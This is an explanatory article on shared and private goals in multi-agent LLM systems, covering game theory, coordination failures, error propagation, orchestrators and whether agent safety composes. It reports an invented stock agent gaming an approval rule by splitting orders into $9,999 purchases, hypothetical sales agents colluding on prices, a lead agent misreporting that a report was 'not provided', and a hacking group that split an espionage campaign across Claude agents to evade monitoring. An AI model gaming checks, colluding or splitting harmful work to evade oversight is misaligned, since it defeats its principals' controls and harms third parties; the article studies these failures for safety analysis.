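# Shared goals and private objectives in multi-agent LLM systems: how safety analysis differs

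## What makes the goals of several agents shared or private?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. An LLM agent combines such a model with tools, a memory and a way to exchange messages, and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. A multi-agent LLM system is a group of these agents whose actions affect one another's results. Companies began with single agents for jobs such as sorting email or writing code. They are starting to deploy groups, partly because business units automate their own work and then find that it overlaps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a guide from the Gradient Institute, gives the example of an agent that processes new hires and has to deal with the agents that set up computer accounts and payroll.

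Each such agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Several agents may serve one principal and work as a team towards one goal. Agents of different principals may also meet, each with a goal that the others do not share and perhaps do not know. Safety analysis has to treat these cases differently because messages from teammates and counterparties deserve different degrees of trust, and because smooth cooperation between agents is desirable in a project team but undesirable in an auction.

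### One purchase, two settings

Suppose a company needs 200 laptops. Its purchasing system has an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator assigns work to three subagents: one collects each department's requirements, one compares models, and one negotiates with suppliers. The negotiating subagent deals with a sales agent run by a computer dealer. The company is the principal of its four agents, and the dealer is the principal of the sales agent.

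The four buying agents share one objective, which is to get suitable machines on time at the lowest total cost. They form a shared-goal system because any outcome that is better by one agent's objective is better by every agent's. In the sale, the company and the dealer have private objectives that partly conflict. Suppose the company would pay up to $1,000 per laptop and the dealer breaks even at $800. At a price of $900, each side gains $100 per machine, or $20,000 on the order. Every $10 change in the price moves $2,000 from one side to the other, but if the talks fail, neither side gains anything. The deployment therefore contains both settings, since the negotiating subagent shares a goal with the other buying agents and bargains with a dealer whose objective differs from theirs.

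Game theorists classify settings by comparing how the agents rank the possible outcomes. In a common-interest setting, the rankings are identical. In a constant-sum setting, they are completely opposed, because the payoffs always add up to the same total and one agent can gain only what another loses. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' objectives partly overlap. The laptop sale is mixed-motive. It would become constant-sum if the two firms had already committed to trade and had only the price left to negotiate, since their combined gains would then be $200 per laptop at any price. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) hold that virtually all real-world strategic interactions of interest are mixed-motive, in the Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

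An "objective" here is just a ranking of outcomes, which an LLM agent gets from its instructions, its training or the way its principal scores it. (Agents sometimes depart from the goals their principals gave them, but the definitions take the assigned goal as the one the agent pursues.)

Two agents with identically worded goals can still be rivals. If a company scores two subagents on "get your quote accepted" and can accept only one quote, their goals are symmetric, but their preferences are opposed because each wants its own quote to win. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two contestants who want a prize that only one can win. They do not have a common interest, whereas two members of a team that wins or loses the prize together do. Let u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y) be the payoffs to agents 1 and 2 when agent 1 does x and agent 2 does y. Symmetry requires u₁(x, y) = u₂(y, x), so that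 the agents would swap payoffs if they swapped actions. Common interest requires u₁(x, y) = u₂(x, y) for every pair of actions. People rarely meet this condition, as even teammates care who scores the winning point. Developers of AI agents can meet it much more easily by giving several agents the same goal, and much of the research on cooperation in AI has studied only this case.

### One payoff table, two readings

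For example, two buying subagents might both be looking for suppliers. Each can share its leads with the other (cooperate) or use the other's leads while withholding its own (defect). The payoffs below are the number of good quotes each subagent gets, with subagent A's number first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the company scores both subagents on the total number of quotes, each maximises the sum of the two numbers. If B cooperates, the total is 6 when A cooperates and 5 when A defects. If B defects, the total is 5 when A cooperates and 2 when A defects, so each subagent does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

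If the company scores each subagent on its own quotes, the same table has the opposite solution. If the other subagent cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Each subagent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own.

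The numbers in the table are the same under each reading. Someone who saw only the quotes could not tell which game the subagents were in without knowing what each of them maximises.

Goals can also be partly shared. If each subagent maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's, goals are fully private at w = 0 and fully shared at w = 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w exceeds 1/4. Both subagents therefore cooperate when w is above 2/3, even if neither gives the other's payoff full weight, and both defect when w is below 1/4. Between those values, each subagent does best by choosing the opposite of the other's action.

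A shared goal does not by itself determine what each agent should do, either. If the 5 in the table were a 7, the total would be 6 when both cooperate, 7 when exactly one defects, and 2 when both defect. Two subagents that both maximise the total would agree about which outcomes are best, but they would still have to settle which one defects. If each assumed that it should, both would defect and the total would be 2.

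### Objectives, control and principals

Descriptions of multi-agent systems often conflate three separate questions: whether the agents share objectives, who directs their work, and how many principals they have. It isn't safe to infer that agents share objectives because an orchestrator directs them, or that their objectives are private because they work as a network of peers.

In the Gradient Institute's guide, Reid and colleagues list network topology (which agents can communicate with which) and objective structure (how goals and tasks are distributed among the agents) as separate features of a system. They cover only governed systems, in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed, and describe four canonical settings.

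| Setting | Who directs the work | Objectives | Exposure to mixed motives, per Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent equivalent | One agent does the whole task | One | None |
| Centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates | The orchestrator | Main task for the orchestrator, a sub-task for each delegate | Some |
| Collaborative swarm | No central controller; the agents divide the work among themselves | One shared high-level goal | Some |
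| Distributed autonomous task force | Each agent runs its own domain | A separate, lasting task for each agent | High |

Every row has a single organisation as its only principal. Control and objectives vary independently. The swarm and the task force both lack a central controller, but only one of them has a common goal. The company's buying team belongs in the orchestrator row. The sale fits none of the rows because the company does not control the dealer's agent.

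Agents that serve the same principal can therefore still have different goals. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer that runs two agents, one to keep products in stock and the other to keep cash from being tied up in unsold inventory. The stock agent orders three months of reserves, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order "critical". When the cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and surpluses, while both agents meet their own targets. These failures don't require a malfunction, because the retailer gave the agents conflicting objectives.

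The orchestrator setting carries a milder form of the same risk. A delegate told only to "find the cheapest 14-inch model" ranks outcomes the same way as the orchestrator as long as the company needs only a low price. Once battery life matters too, their rankings differ.

Conversely, several principals can have nearly the same goal. Hammond and colleagues mention two autonomous vehicles on the same road. Their owners have never met, but a collision would harm both of them far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either, so analysts can treat the pair as approximately common-interest. An orchestrator may also direct agents that do not share its objective at all, such as subagents that outside vendors supply to a company and bill by the job.

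Even a single agent's principals can be hard to count. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. The dealer's sales agent could well have a similar set of principals, including the dealer as operator and the company that made its model. For most of what follows, it is enough to ask whose ranking of outcomes the agent acts on when its principals disagree.

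### The formal models

The formal models of shared and private goals described below differ in a single symbol. Both extend the Markov decision process, in which an agent acts, the world moves from one state to another with some probability, and the agent collects a reward. In the partially observable version (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state and must act on observations that give incomplete evidence of it.

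Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, extended this model to several agents. Their decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, has these parts:

- a finite set I of agents and a finite set S of states;
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of actions and a set Ωᵢ of possible observations;
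- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ);
- an observation function O(o | a, s′), the probability that the agents then receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₘ), one each;
- one reward function R(s, a), which depends on the state and on the actions of all the agents.

Each agent follows a local policy δᵢ, which maps the history of its own observations to an action. The agents share a single reward function R, and the problem is to find the joint policy (δ₁, …, δₘ) that maximises the expected total reward E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ)] over a fixed number of steps.

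The partially observable stochastic game (POSG) replaces the shared reward function R with a separate function Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent and keeps everything else the same. Each agent maximises the expected sum of its own rewards. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) defines the Dec-POMDP as the special case in which R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. A two-agent game is constant-sum if R₁ + R₂ never varies. The laptop purchase, with all five agents included, is a POSG in which the four buying agents share one reward function and the sales agent has another.

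The change of symbol also affects what counts as a solution. A team has a best joint policy, and an analyst can measure how far the agents fall short of it. In a game, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the analyst looks for an equilibrium. There are often several, and the analyst must then explain why the agents would reach one rather than another.

### When a team amounts to one decision-maker

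Buying agents that all share a goal can be treated as a single agent if communication between them is free. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which dates from 2002, define a team as agents that have one joint utility function and no private goals. In their model, the team's reward is the sum of a part for actions and a part for messages. The message part is zero or negative, because messages have no value in themselves and may reduce the reward. Communication is free when that part is always zero.

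They prove that when communication is free, no policy beats one in which every agent reports each observation to all the others. This is because agents that report everything can imitate any other policy. Suppose another policy, possibly one in which agents keep quiet or lie, earns the team an expected reward K. If every agent reports everything instead, each one knows all the observations, so it can work out which messages the others would have sent under the old policy, reconstruct what it would have believed, and act exactly as before. The team's expected reward is still K, and it may be able to use the extra information to earn more.

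All the agents now have the same history, so a single imaginary controller can replace them. Its observations are the joint observations (o₁, …, oₘ), its actions are the joint actions (a₁, …, aₘ), and its reward is R. Any policy for this controller specifies each agent's actions. The team's problem is therefore an ordinary single-agent POMDP, which the analyst can analyze with single-agent methods.

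For this result, Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and correctly, that agents remember everything, and that all of them know the same model of the problem. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) likewise limits the centralised treatment to communication without noise, penalties or delays. The result also requires a shared reward. If the buyer's negotiating agent told the dealer's agent that the company would pay up to $1,000, the dealer's agent could ignore the figure and bargain as before, but its objective would give it a strong reason to raise the price. Giving the other side more information can therefore lower an agent's own reward, so the proof that sharing information never lowers the reward applies only to teams.

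Communication between agents can be limited. The basic Dec-POMDP models the extreme case, in which agents "cannot explicitly share information" (*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, 2026). Bernstein and colleagues had in mind robots that push a box together and lose working time whenever they stop to exchange messages. Between messages, each robot can rely only on its own sensors.

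A single agent can summarise everything it has observed in a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and plan from that. Team members who observe different things hold different beliefs, and each must allow for what the others may have observed and how they may act on it. In *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004) therefore conclude that members of a robot team cannot simply run single-agent methods in parallel and need tools from game theory, even though none of them has a private goal.

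Complexity theory gives a measure of the difference. The single-agent problem is PSPACE-complete: a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents the problem is NEXP-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm and most likely means running times that grow doubly exponentially in the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that when each message carries a penalty, planning in advance when to communicate is as hard as the general problem without communication, even if every exchange gives the agents complete information.

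Planning for agents that share a reward is hard even when the team is very small. Bernstein, Hansen and their co-authors tested their planning algorithm on two network nodes that share a channel. Only one node can transmit at a time, and both earn a reward of 1 for each message that gets through. At every step a node either sends or waits, then receives one of two noisy signals indicating whether there was a collision. A plan for four steps must cover 15 possible situations (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 plans for each node and over a billion pairs of plans. On a machine with two gigabytes of memory, a brute-force search ran out of memory after three steps. The algorithm completed a fourth by discarding about 99 per cent of the candidate plans. Computers have more memory now than in 2004, but the number of plans grows far faster with each added step.

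LLM agents are in some respects close to the free-communication case, because they exchange messages easily and in plain language. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its intended action, since the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate. They expect problems when complexity, delay or privacy interferes. Those limits are common in practice, and some are deliberate. A principal often splits a task among agents because it would be intractably complex for one, and in the orchestrator setting the delegates generally do not see the full task. If the subagent that compares laptop models sends back a three-line summary, the orchestrator bases its decision on that summary. A system that passed every observation to every agent would meet the theorem's conditions but lose much of the reason for having several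 agents.

### Objectives against the wish for cooperation

Cooperation may not always be desirable, so Hammond and colleagues also ask whether the people who design or depend on the system want the agents to cooperate. They classify failures by the answer and by the agents' objectives.

| Agents' objectives | Cooperation desirable | Cooperation undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Miscoordination | Collusion |
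| Mixed | Conflict | Collusion |
| Opposing | Not applicable | Collusion |

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. For example, two buying subagents might each order the full 200 laptops because each assumed the other would not. Because the agents share one reward, there is a definite optimum, and they miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of it.

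Conflict here means any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no agent can do better without another doing worse. This is broader than the ordinary meaning. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also a laptop sale that falls through when any price between $800 and $1,000 would have suited both firms. One cell of the grid is empty because in a constant-sum setting an agent can gain only at another's expense, so the agents have nothing to gain by cooperating.

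Collusion is cooperation between agents when the rules or the interests of third parties require them to act independently. If the company asks three dealers for quotes and their sales agents agree on a common high price, the agents have cooperated successfully, to the company's detriment. Economists and lawyers usually use the term for secret dealings between selfish competitors. Hammond and colleagues extend it to agents with complementary interests whose cooperation is unwanted, so the column extends beyond the mixed-motive row.

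The grid can classify the same outcome differently depending on what the agents were trying to maximise. In one cell of the payoff table, both subagents defect and get 1 each. If they were maximising the total, this is miscoordination. One of them made a mistake or lacked information, and a better plan or communication channel would help. If each was maximising its own payoff, this is conflict, and neither made a mistake. Better information would not change what they do, so the company would have to change the incentives. The definition of conflict also excludes the outcome 5, 0, even though the company gets fewer quotes than it could have had. That outcome lies on the Pareto frontier because no other cell gives the defector as much.

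Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and reasoning about other agents. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives conflict with the outcome people want, and a more capable agent pursues its objective more effectively. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish failures caused by incompetence or security holes, which can occur in any of these cases.

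The row depends on what the agents maximise, which a principal can set and an investigator can try to find out, while the column depends on who is judging. The company wants the dealers' agents to compete, but the dealers would rather they did not, and deciding which of them is entitled to what it wants requires an outside rule, such as competition law.

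## How do agents that share a goal fail?

An analyst can measure miscoordination as V* − V, where V* is the expected reward of the best joint policy and V is the expected reward of the policies the agents actually follow. This shortfall can be large even if every agent is competent, because a common goal often has several best solutions that work only if all the agents follow the same one.

Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road, and the drivers get a reward of 1 if they pass each other and 0 if they crash. They pass if both keep left or if both keep right, so either plan achieves V* = 1. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash, even though each is following half of an optimal plan. If each driver picks a side by tossing a coin, V is 1/2.

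An agent that does well alone, or with copies of itself, may still fail with a partner that learned a different convention. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a developer can perfect a program in isolation. Hammond and colleagues point out that common-interest settings offer no such guarantee.

Agents that share a goal can fail together even when each does what it learned to do. Researchers demonstrated this with models that are now several generations old. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A vision model described a traffic scene to both copies, and each chose an action. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations,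 while the two trained copies failed in 31 of 40. The researchers built the clash into the training data, so the result can't show how often deployed agents would clash.

LLM agents that can exchange messages could settle a coordination question with one message, but only if one of them notices the question. Two buying subagents, for example, won't discuss who orders the laptops unless one of them realises that the other might order them too. Learning from experience only partly helps, because when a team shares one reward, an agent cannot easily tell whose action earned or lost it.

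### Errors that pass from step to step

Agents can agree on a plan and still fail because one of them hands a mistake to the next. Suppose the laptop purchase takes ten steps, each agent gets its step right 95 per cent of the time, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The purchase goes right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If a check after each step corrects 80 per cent of the mistakes, the chance that a step leaves a mistake behind falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent, and the purchase goes right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

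With n steps, an error rate p and a catch rate d, the probability of success is (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses similar assumptions to show that a group of n agents is at most n times as likely to fail as a single agent if each does one part, their errors are independent and nobody checks the parts. The ten unchecked steps come fairly close to that limit, failing 40 per cent of the time, eight times as often as one step. With the check, they fail about twice as often as one unchecked step.

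Mistakes in text are often partial, and they compound too. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers each time. Current models would probably lose less, but any steady loss compounds over a long enough chain.

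The 90 per cent figure holds only if the check catches 80 per cent of the mistakes these agents actually make. Suppose the developer measured the 80 per cent on planted errors, and the checking agent runs on the same model as the agents it checks. If it overlooks much of what they overlook and catches only 40 per cent of their mistakes, each step has a 3 per cent chance of leaving an uncaught mistake, and the purchase goes right 74 per cent of the time. Shared mistakes also make voting less reliable. Three agents that are each right 90 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 97 per cent of the time if they err independently, but only 90 per cent if they always err together.

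### Many copies of one model

The assumption that agents behave independently of one another is likely to be false when they are built on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents as "low variance". Agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model, so agents that share these tend to do the same thing even when they have a huge range of options.

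In an early version of an experiment where agents built a computer game together, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together while each created something impressive, more than half chose to build a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

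Only the last of these cases involves shared failures as well as choices. Anthropic expects less conformity in ordinary use, where agents will have different histories and presumably won't all run on Claude. Hammond and colleagues expect correlated failures across many deployments, because few companies can afford to train leading models and the training data overlap heavily. They don't measure how strongly different agents' errors correlate.

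Similarity between agents can also help a team. The unspecialised driving models rarely got in the way of an emergency vehicle, presumably because they had the same habits. Suppose two agents choose between options A and B without talking, and each picks A with probability p. Their choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 they match 82 per cent of the time and differ 18 per cent of the time, and no value of p makes them differ more than half the time. Copies of one model are therefore well suited to choosing the same side of the road, but badly suited to dividing up work unless something distinguishes them. Two identical buying subagents, for example, may both order the 200 laptops.

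### What the records of failed runs show

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines transcripts from seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks to identify the mistakes agents make in practice. Working with six expert annotators, the researchers drew their categories from the transcripts instead of a fixed list, and refined the definitions until annotators agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). They also built an LLM annotator to label further runs. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories.

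| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task specification, disobeys its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history, or doesn't know when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its own reasoning |
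| Task verification | The system stops too early, checks its result incompletely or not at all, or checks it incorrectly |

"Misalignment" here means that agents coordinate poorly and doesn't imply that they have different goals. It accounts for only about a third of the failures. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which sound most like breakdowns of teamwork, each make up less than 2 per cent of failures, while disobeying the task specification makes up more than a tenth. A single agent could commit many of the 14 types of failure on its own. Cemri and colleagues nevertheless place much of the blame on how developers put the systems together, and two redesigns raised success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 per cent.

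Their runs used models from around 2024 and early 2025, but work with newer models also supports their emphasis on verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 modes to both failed and successful runs of an LLM investigation system. Incorrect verification distinguished the two groups best with every model tested. With Gemini-3-Flash, it occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94 and 50 per cent. Because half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a faulty check, finding one in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

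*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a failure that no single mode in the taxonomy describes well. It examined groups of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets, and in one case the agents drifted towards a midpoint between their estimates for the sake of consensus. Two other cases did fit the taxonomy. In one, criticism from peers made the group drop a correct minority view, and in the other, later agents turned thin evidence from earlier ones into a confident forecast.

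The largest revision to earlier work concerns teams whose agents have separate workspaces. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies assume one orchestrator, a shared workspace or a single principal. They recorded more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which each agent had its own documents and tools and could communicate with the others only by message. The scenarios range from cooperative to competitive. The cooperative ones are relevant to miscoordination even though the agents formally serve different principals.

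In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to prepare a document with the help of two to four specialists, who held material that it lacked. It could list the other agents and write to any of them. Whether it contacted them depended mostly on whether the task prompt named the documents they held. When the lead had to notice for itself that something was missing, it often contacted nobody. One lead stated that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had the report and the lead could have asked for it. Leads also submitted their work before the specialists had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

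These agents shared a goal and had a working channel for free communication, but they didn't use it. Trust is a separate problem, since an agent might disbelieve correct information or believe a false report. Shekkizhar and colleagues used automated tagging with human checks, and they claim only to show which failures occur, not how often.

Percentages from LLM annotators need particular caution. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so someone has to infer the cause from the transcript. When several LLM judges assessed the same outputs using the same definitions, they sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause. The broad finding that systems check their work badly is better supported than the exact share of failures attributed to any one mode.

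### What an orchestrator repairs and what it adds

Many of these failures seem to call for an orchestrator, which can choose one of several good plans, give identical agents different jobs and inspect their work before combining it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks, and held the prompts, tools and computing budget equal. The table shows each kind of team's "error amplification" relative to a single agent and the extra tokens (units of text that a model processes) it used.

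| Architecture | How the agents communicate | Error amplification in transcripts | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not applicable | 1.0 | 0% |
| Independent | Each sends its result to an aggregator, which joins the results without comparing them | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | All agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralised | Each agent communicates only with the orchestrator | 4.4 | 285% |
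| Hybrid | Through an orchestrator, with some direct exchange | 5.1 | 515% |

The error amplification figures favour an orchestrator, but they measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text of the transcripts. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The teams had at most four agents, so under the independence bound above, a ratio of failure probabilities could not exceed 4. Independent teams failed about 63 per cent of tasks on average and single agents about 53 per cent, a ratio of 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

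The structure of the task mattered more. Centralised teams raised the mean score from 0.35 to 0.63 on financial analysis, where agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations in parallel. They lowered the mean score from 0.57 to 0.28 on a planning benchmark set in Minecraft. A single agent crafting a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. In a centralised team, the orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were redundant, and the messages about them used up part of a fixed budget.

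Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, using several agents instead of one lowered performance by 0.3 per cent. Teams tended to help less, or lower performance, where a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The study tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. If the threshold still holds, orchestrated teams are worth their cost on fewer tasks with stronger models.

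An orchestrator also concentrates risk. Even if all ten checked steps of the laptop purchase go right 90 per cent of the time, an orchestrator that misreads one request in 20 lowers the overall success rate to 86 per cent. Checking the subagents more carefully can't correct a misread request, because they may all carry out the wrong instructions correctly.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection that spreads between agents. Let s(t) be the vector of probabilities that each agent holds the error at step t, and let the matrix A record which agents are in contact. Early in the spread, s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)s(t), where β measures how readily an error passes between agents in contact and δ how readily an agent drops it. The error grows when βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A and measures how well connected the group is. In the experiments, errors quickly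 saturated systems with a hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones.

This result and the ranking by Kim and colleagues can both hold, although they seem to conflict. An orchestrator that checks its subagents' work can stop a subagent's error, but an error it makes or misses goes out to all of them in the next round of instructions. Shekkizhar and colleagues found a similar dependence on the central agent. Replacing the lead agent changed scores markedly, whereas replacing specialists under the same lead raised scores about as often as it lowered them.

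Subagents are unlikely to catch the orchestrator's mistakes because they rarely see the whole task. If the orchestrator omits the requirement that the laptops fit the departments' docking stations, the subagent that compares models may follow its instructions correctly and still recommend 200 incompatible machines. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that delegated tasks frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened a principal's limits, such as a price ceiling or a requirement for approval. An ethical constraint can be lost in the same way.

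### Managers in practice

Some work needs little coordination. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, gave them a shared forum, and told them to review one another's findings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that each searched an assigned location alone found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories assigned to the lone agents. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. No agent's search depended on another's, so an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil another agent's work.

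Building a game creates many more dependencies. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. It told some swarms only to form teams. It assigned roles in others, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing, and gave a third group a "CEO" whose assignments the other agents had to accept. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with inscrutable interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow.

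The choice of model made far more difference to how the agents worked together. They submitted changes to the shared code as pull requests, which then had to be merged into the main version. In swarms of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because they kept to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion of their pull requests while also working substantially on files that other agents had written.

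A title alone evidently doesn't make an agent work like the orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, which was built into the flow of work and had every result pass through it. The merge rate is also an incomplete measure of coordination, because a swarm can score well by avoiding joint work. Even the swarms that merged smoothly produced a game that was no fun to play.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested a manager for longer, in a small shop at the company's offices run by an agent called Claudius. In the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and stop Claudius from giving stock away. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of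 store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely.

Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic links this to their shared blind spots. The manager served as a check on Claudius but tended to miss the mistakes Claudius was most likely to make. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

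The shop's finances improved in the second phase. Anthropic had also changed the models, tools and instructions, so the improvement can't be credited to the manager, and Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite the manager. It gives more credit to a rule that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. A supplier's listing can be wrong, but for different reasons than Claudius, so the lookup came closer to the independent check that the arithmetic requires. Anthropic also had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which handled only custom merchandise and left Claudius to sell food and drinks.

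## Does a team of well-behaved agents behave well?

Developers test most models one at a time. If a model refuses to plan a fraud when a tester asks for one, it seems safe to infer that a team of agents built on that model won't plan one either. The inference needs four assumptions:

- each agent keeps to the relevant rules when it works alone;
- it behaves the same way in the team as it does alone;
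- whenever the team's combined work breaks a rule, at least one agent is in a position to see it;
- an agent that sees a violation can stop it.

A safety property "composes" if a group has it because each member does. Reid and colleagues warn that safety often doesn't compose, even when one organisation controls every agent. A team can violate any of these assumptions except the first even when each of its agents has passed its own tests.

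### A lending plan in three parts

Suppose a bank wants more profit from consumer loans and splits the work among three agents. A data agent calculates each zip code's revenue per dollar lent. A segmentation agent sorts the zip codes into a high-revenue group A and a low-revenue group B. A pricing agent is given only the fact that borrowers in group A rarely repay early, and it sets their interest rate at 11 per cent, against 8 per cent for group B. If group A consists mostly of minority neighbourhoods whose borrowers default no more often than anyone else, the bank charges those borrowers an extra $300 a year on a $10,000 loan for the same risk.

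Each step looks like ordinary banking. The discrimination lies in the relation between who is in group A and what they pay, and no agent handles both facts. At another bank, group A might contain the borrowers who default most often, and the higher rate would be justified. Even a scrupulous pricing agent that gets the same one-line description in both cases can't tell them apart unless it asks who is in the group. Checking each step separately is enough only if every combination of acceptable steps is also acceptable. Unlike an error that passes from step to step, this violation doesn't require any agent to do its own job badly.

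Attackers deliberately exploit the same gap between individual and team behavior. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude divide a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was spread across the agents.

### An experiment with whole organisations

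In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams also go wrong when nobody is trying to misuse them. They built "AI organizations", groups of agents with different roles that exchange messages and work towards a common goal, and gave them 12 tasks. Five of the eight authors work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude Opus 4.1 model.

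A simulated consultancy received ten client requests for business plans. Each request was modelled on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person, for example over cheating on emissions tests. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the final proposal.

The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents and the coders approved one another's changes. In one, the team had to write a program that recommends the 50 news articles likely to get the most views, using data in which misinformation tended to get more views. In the other, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

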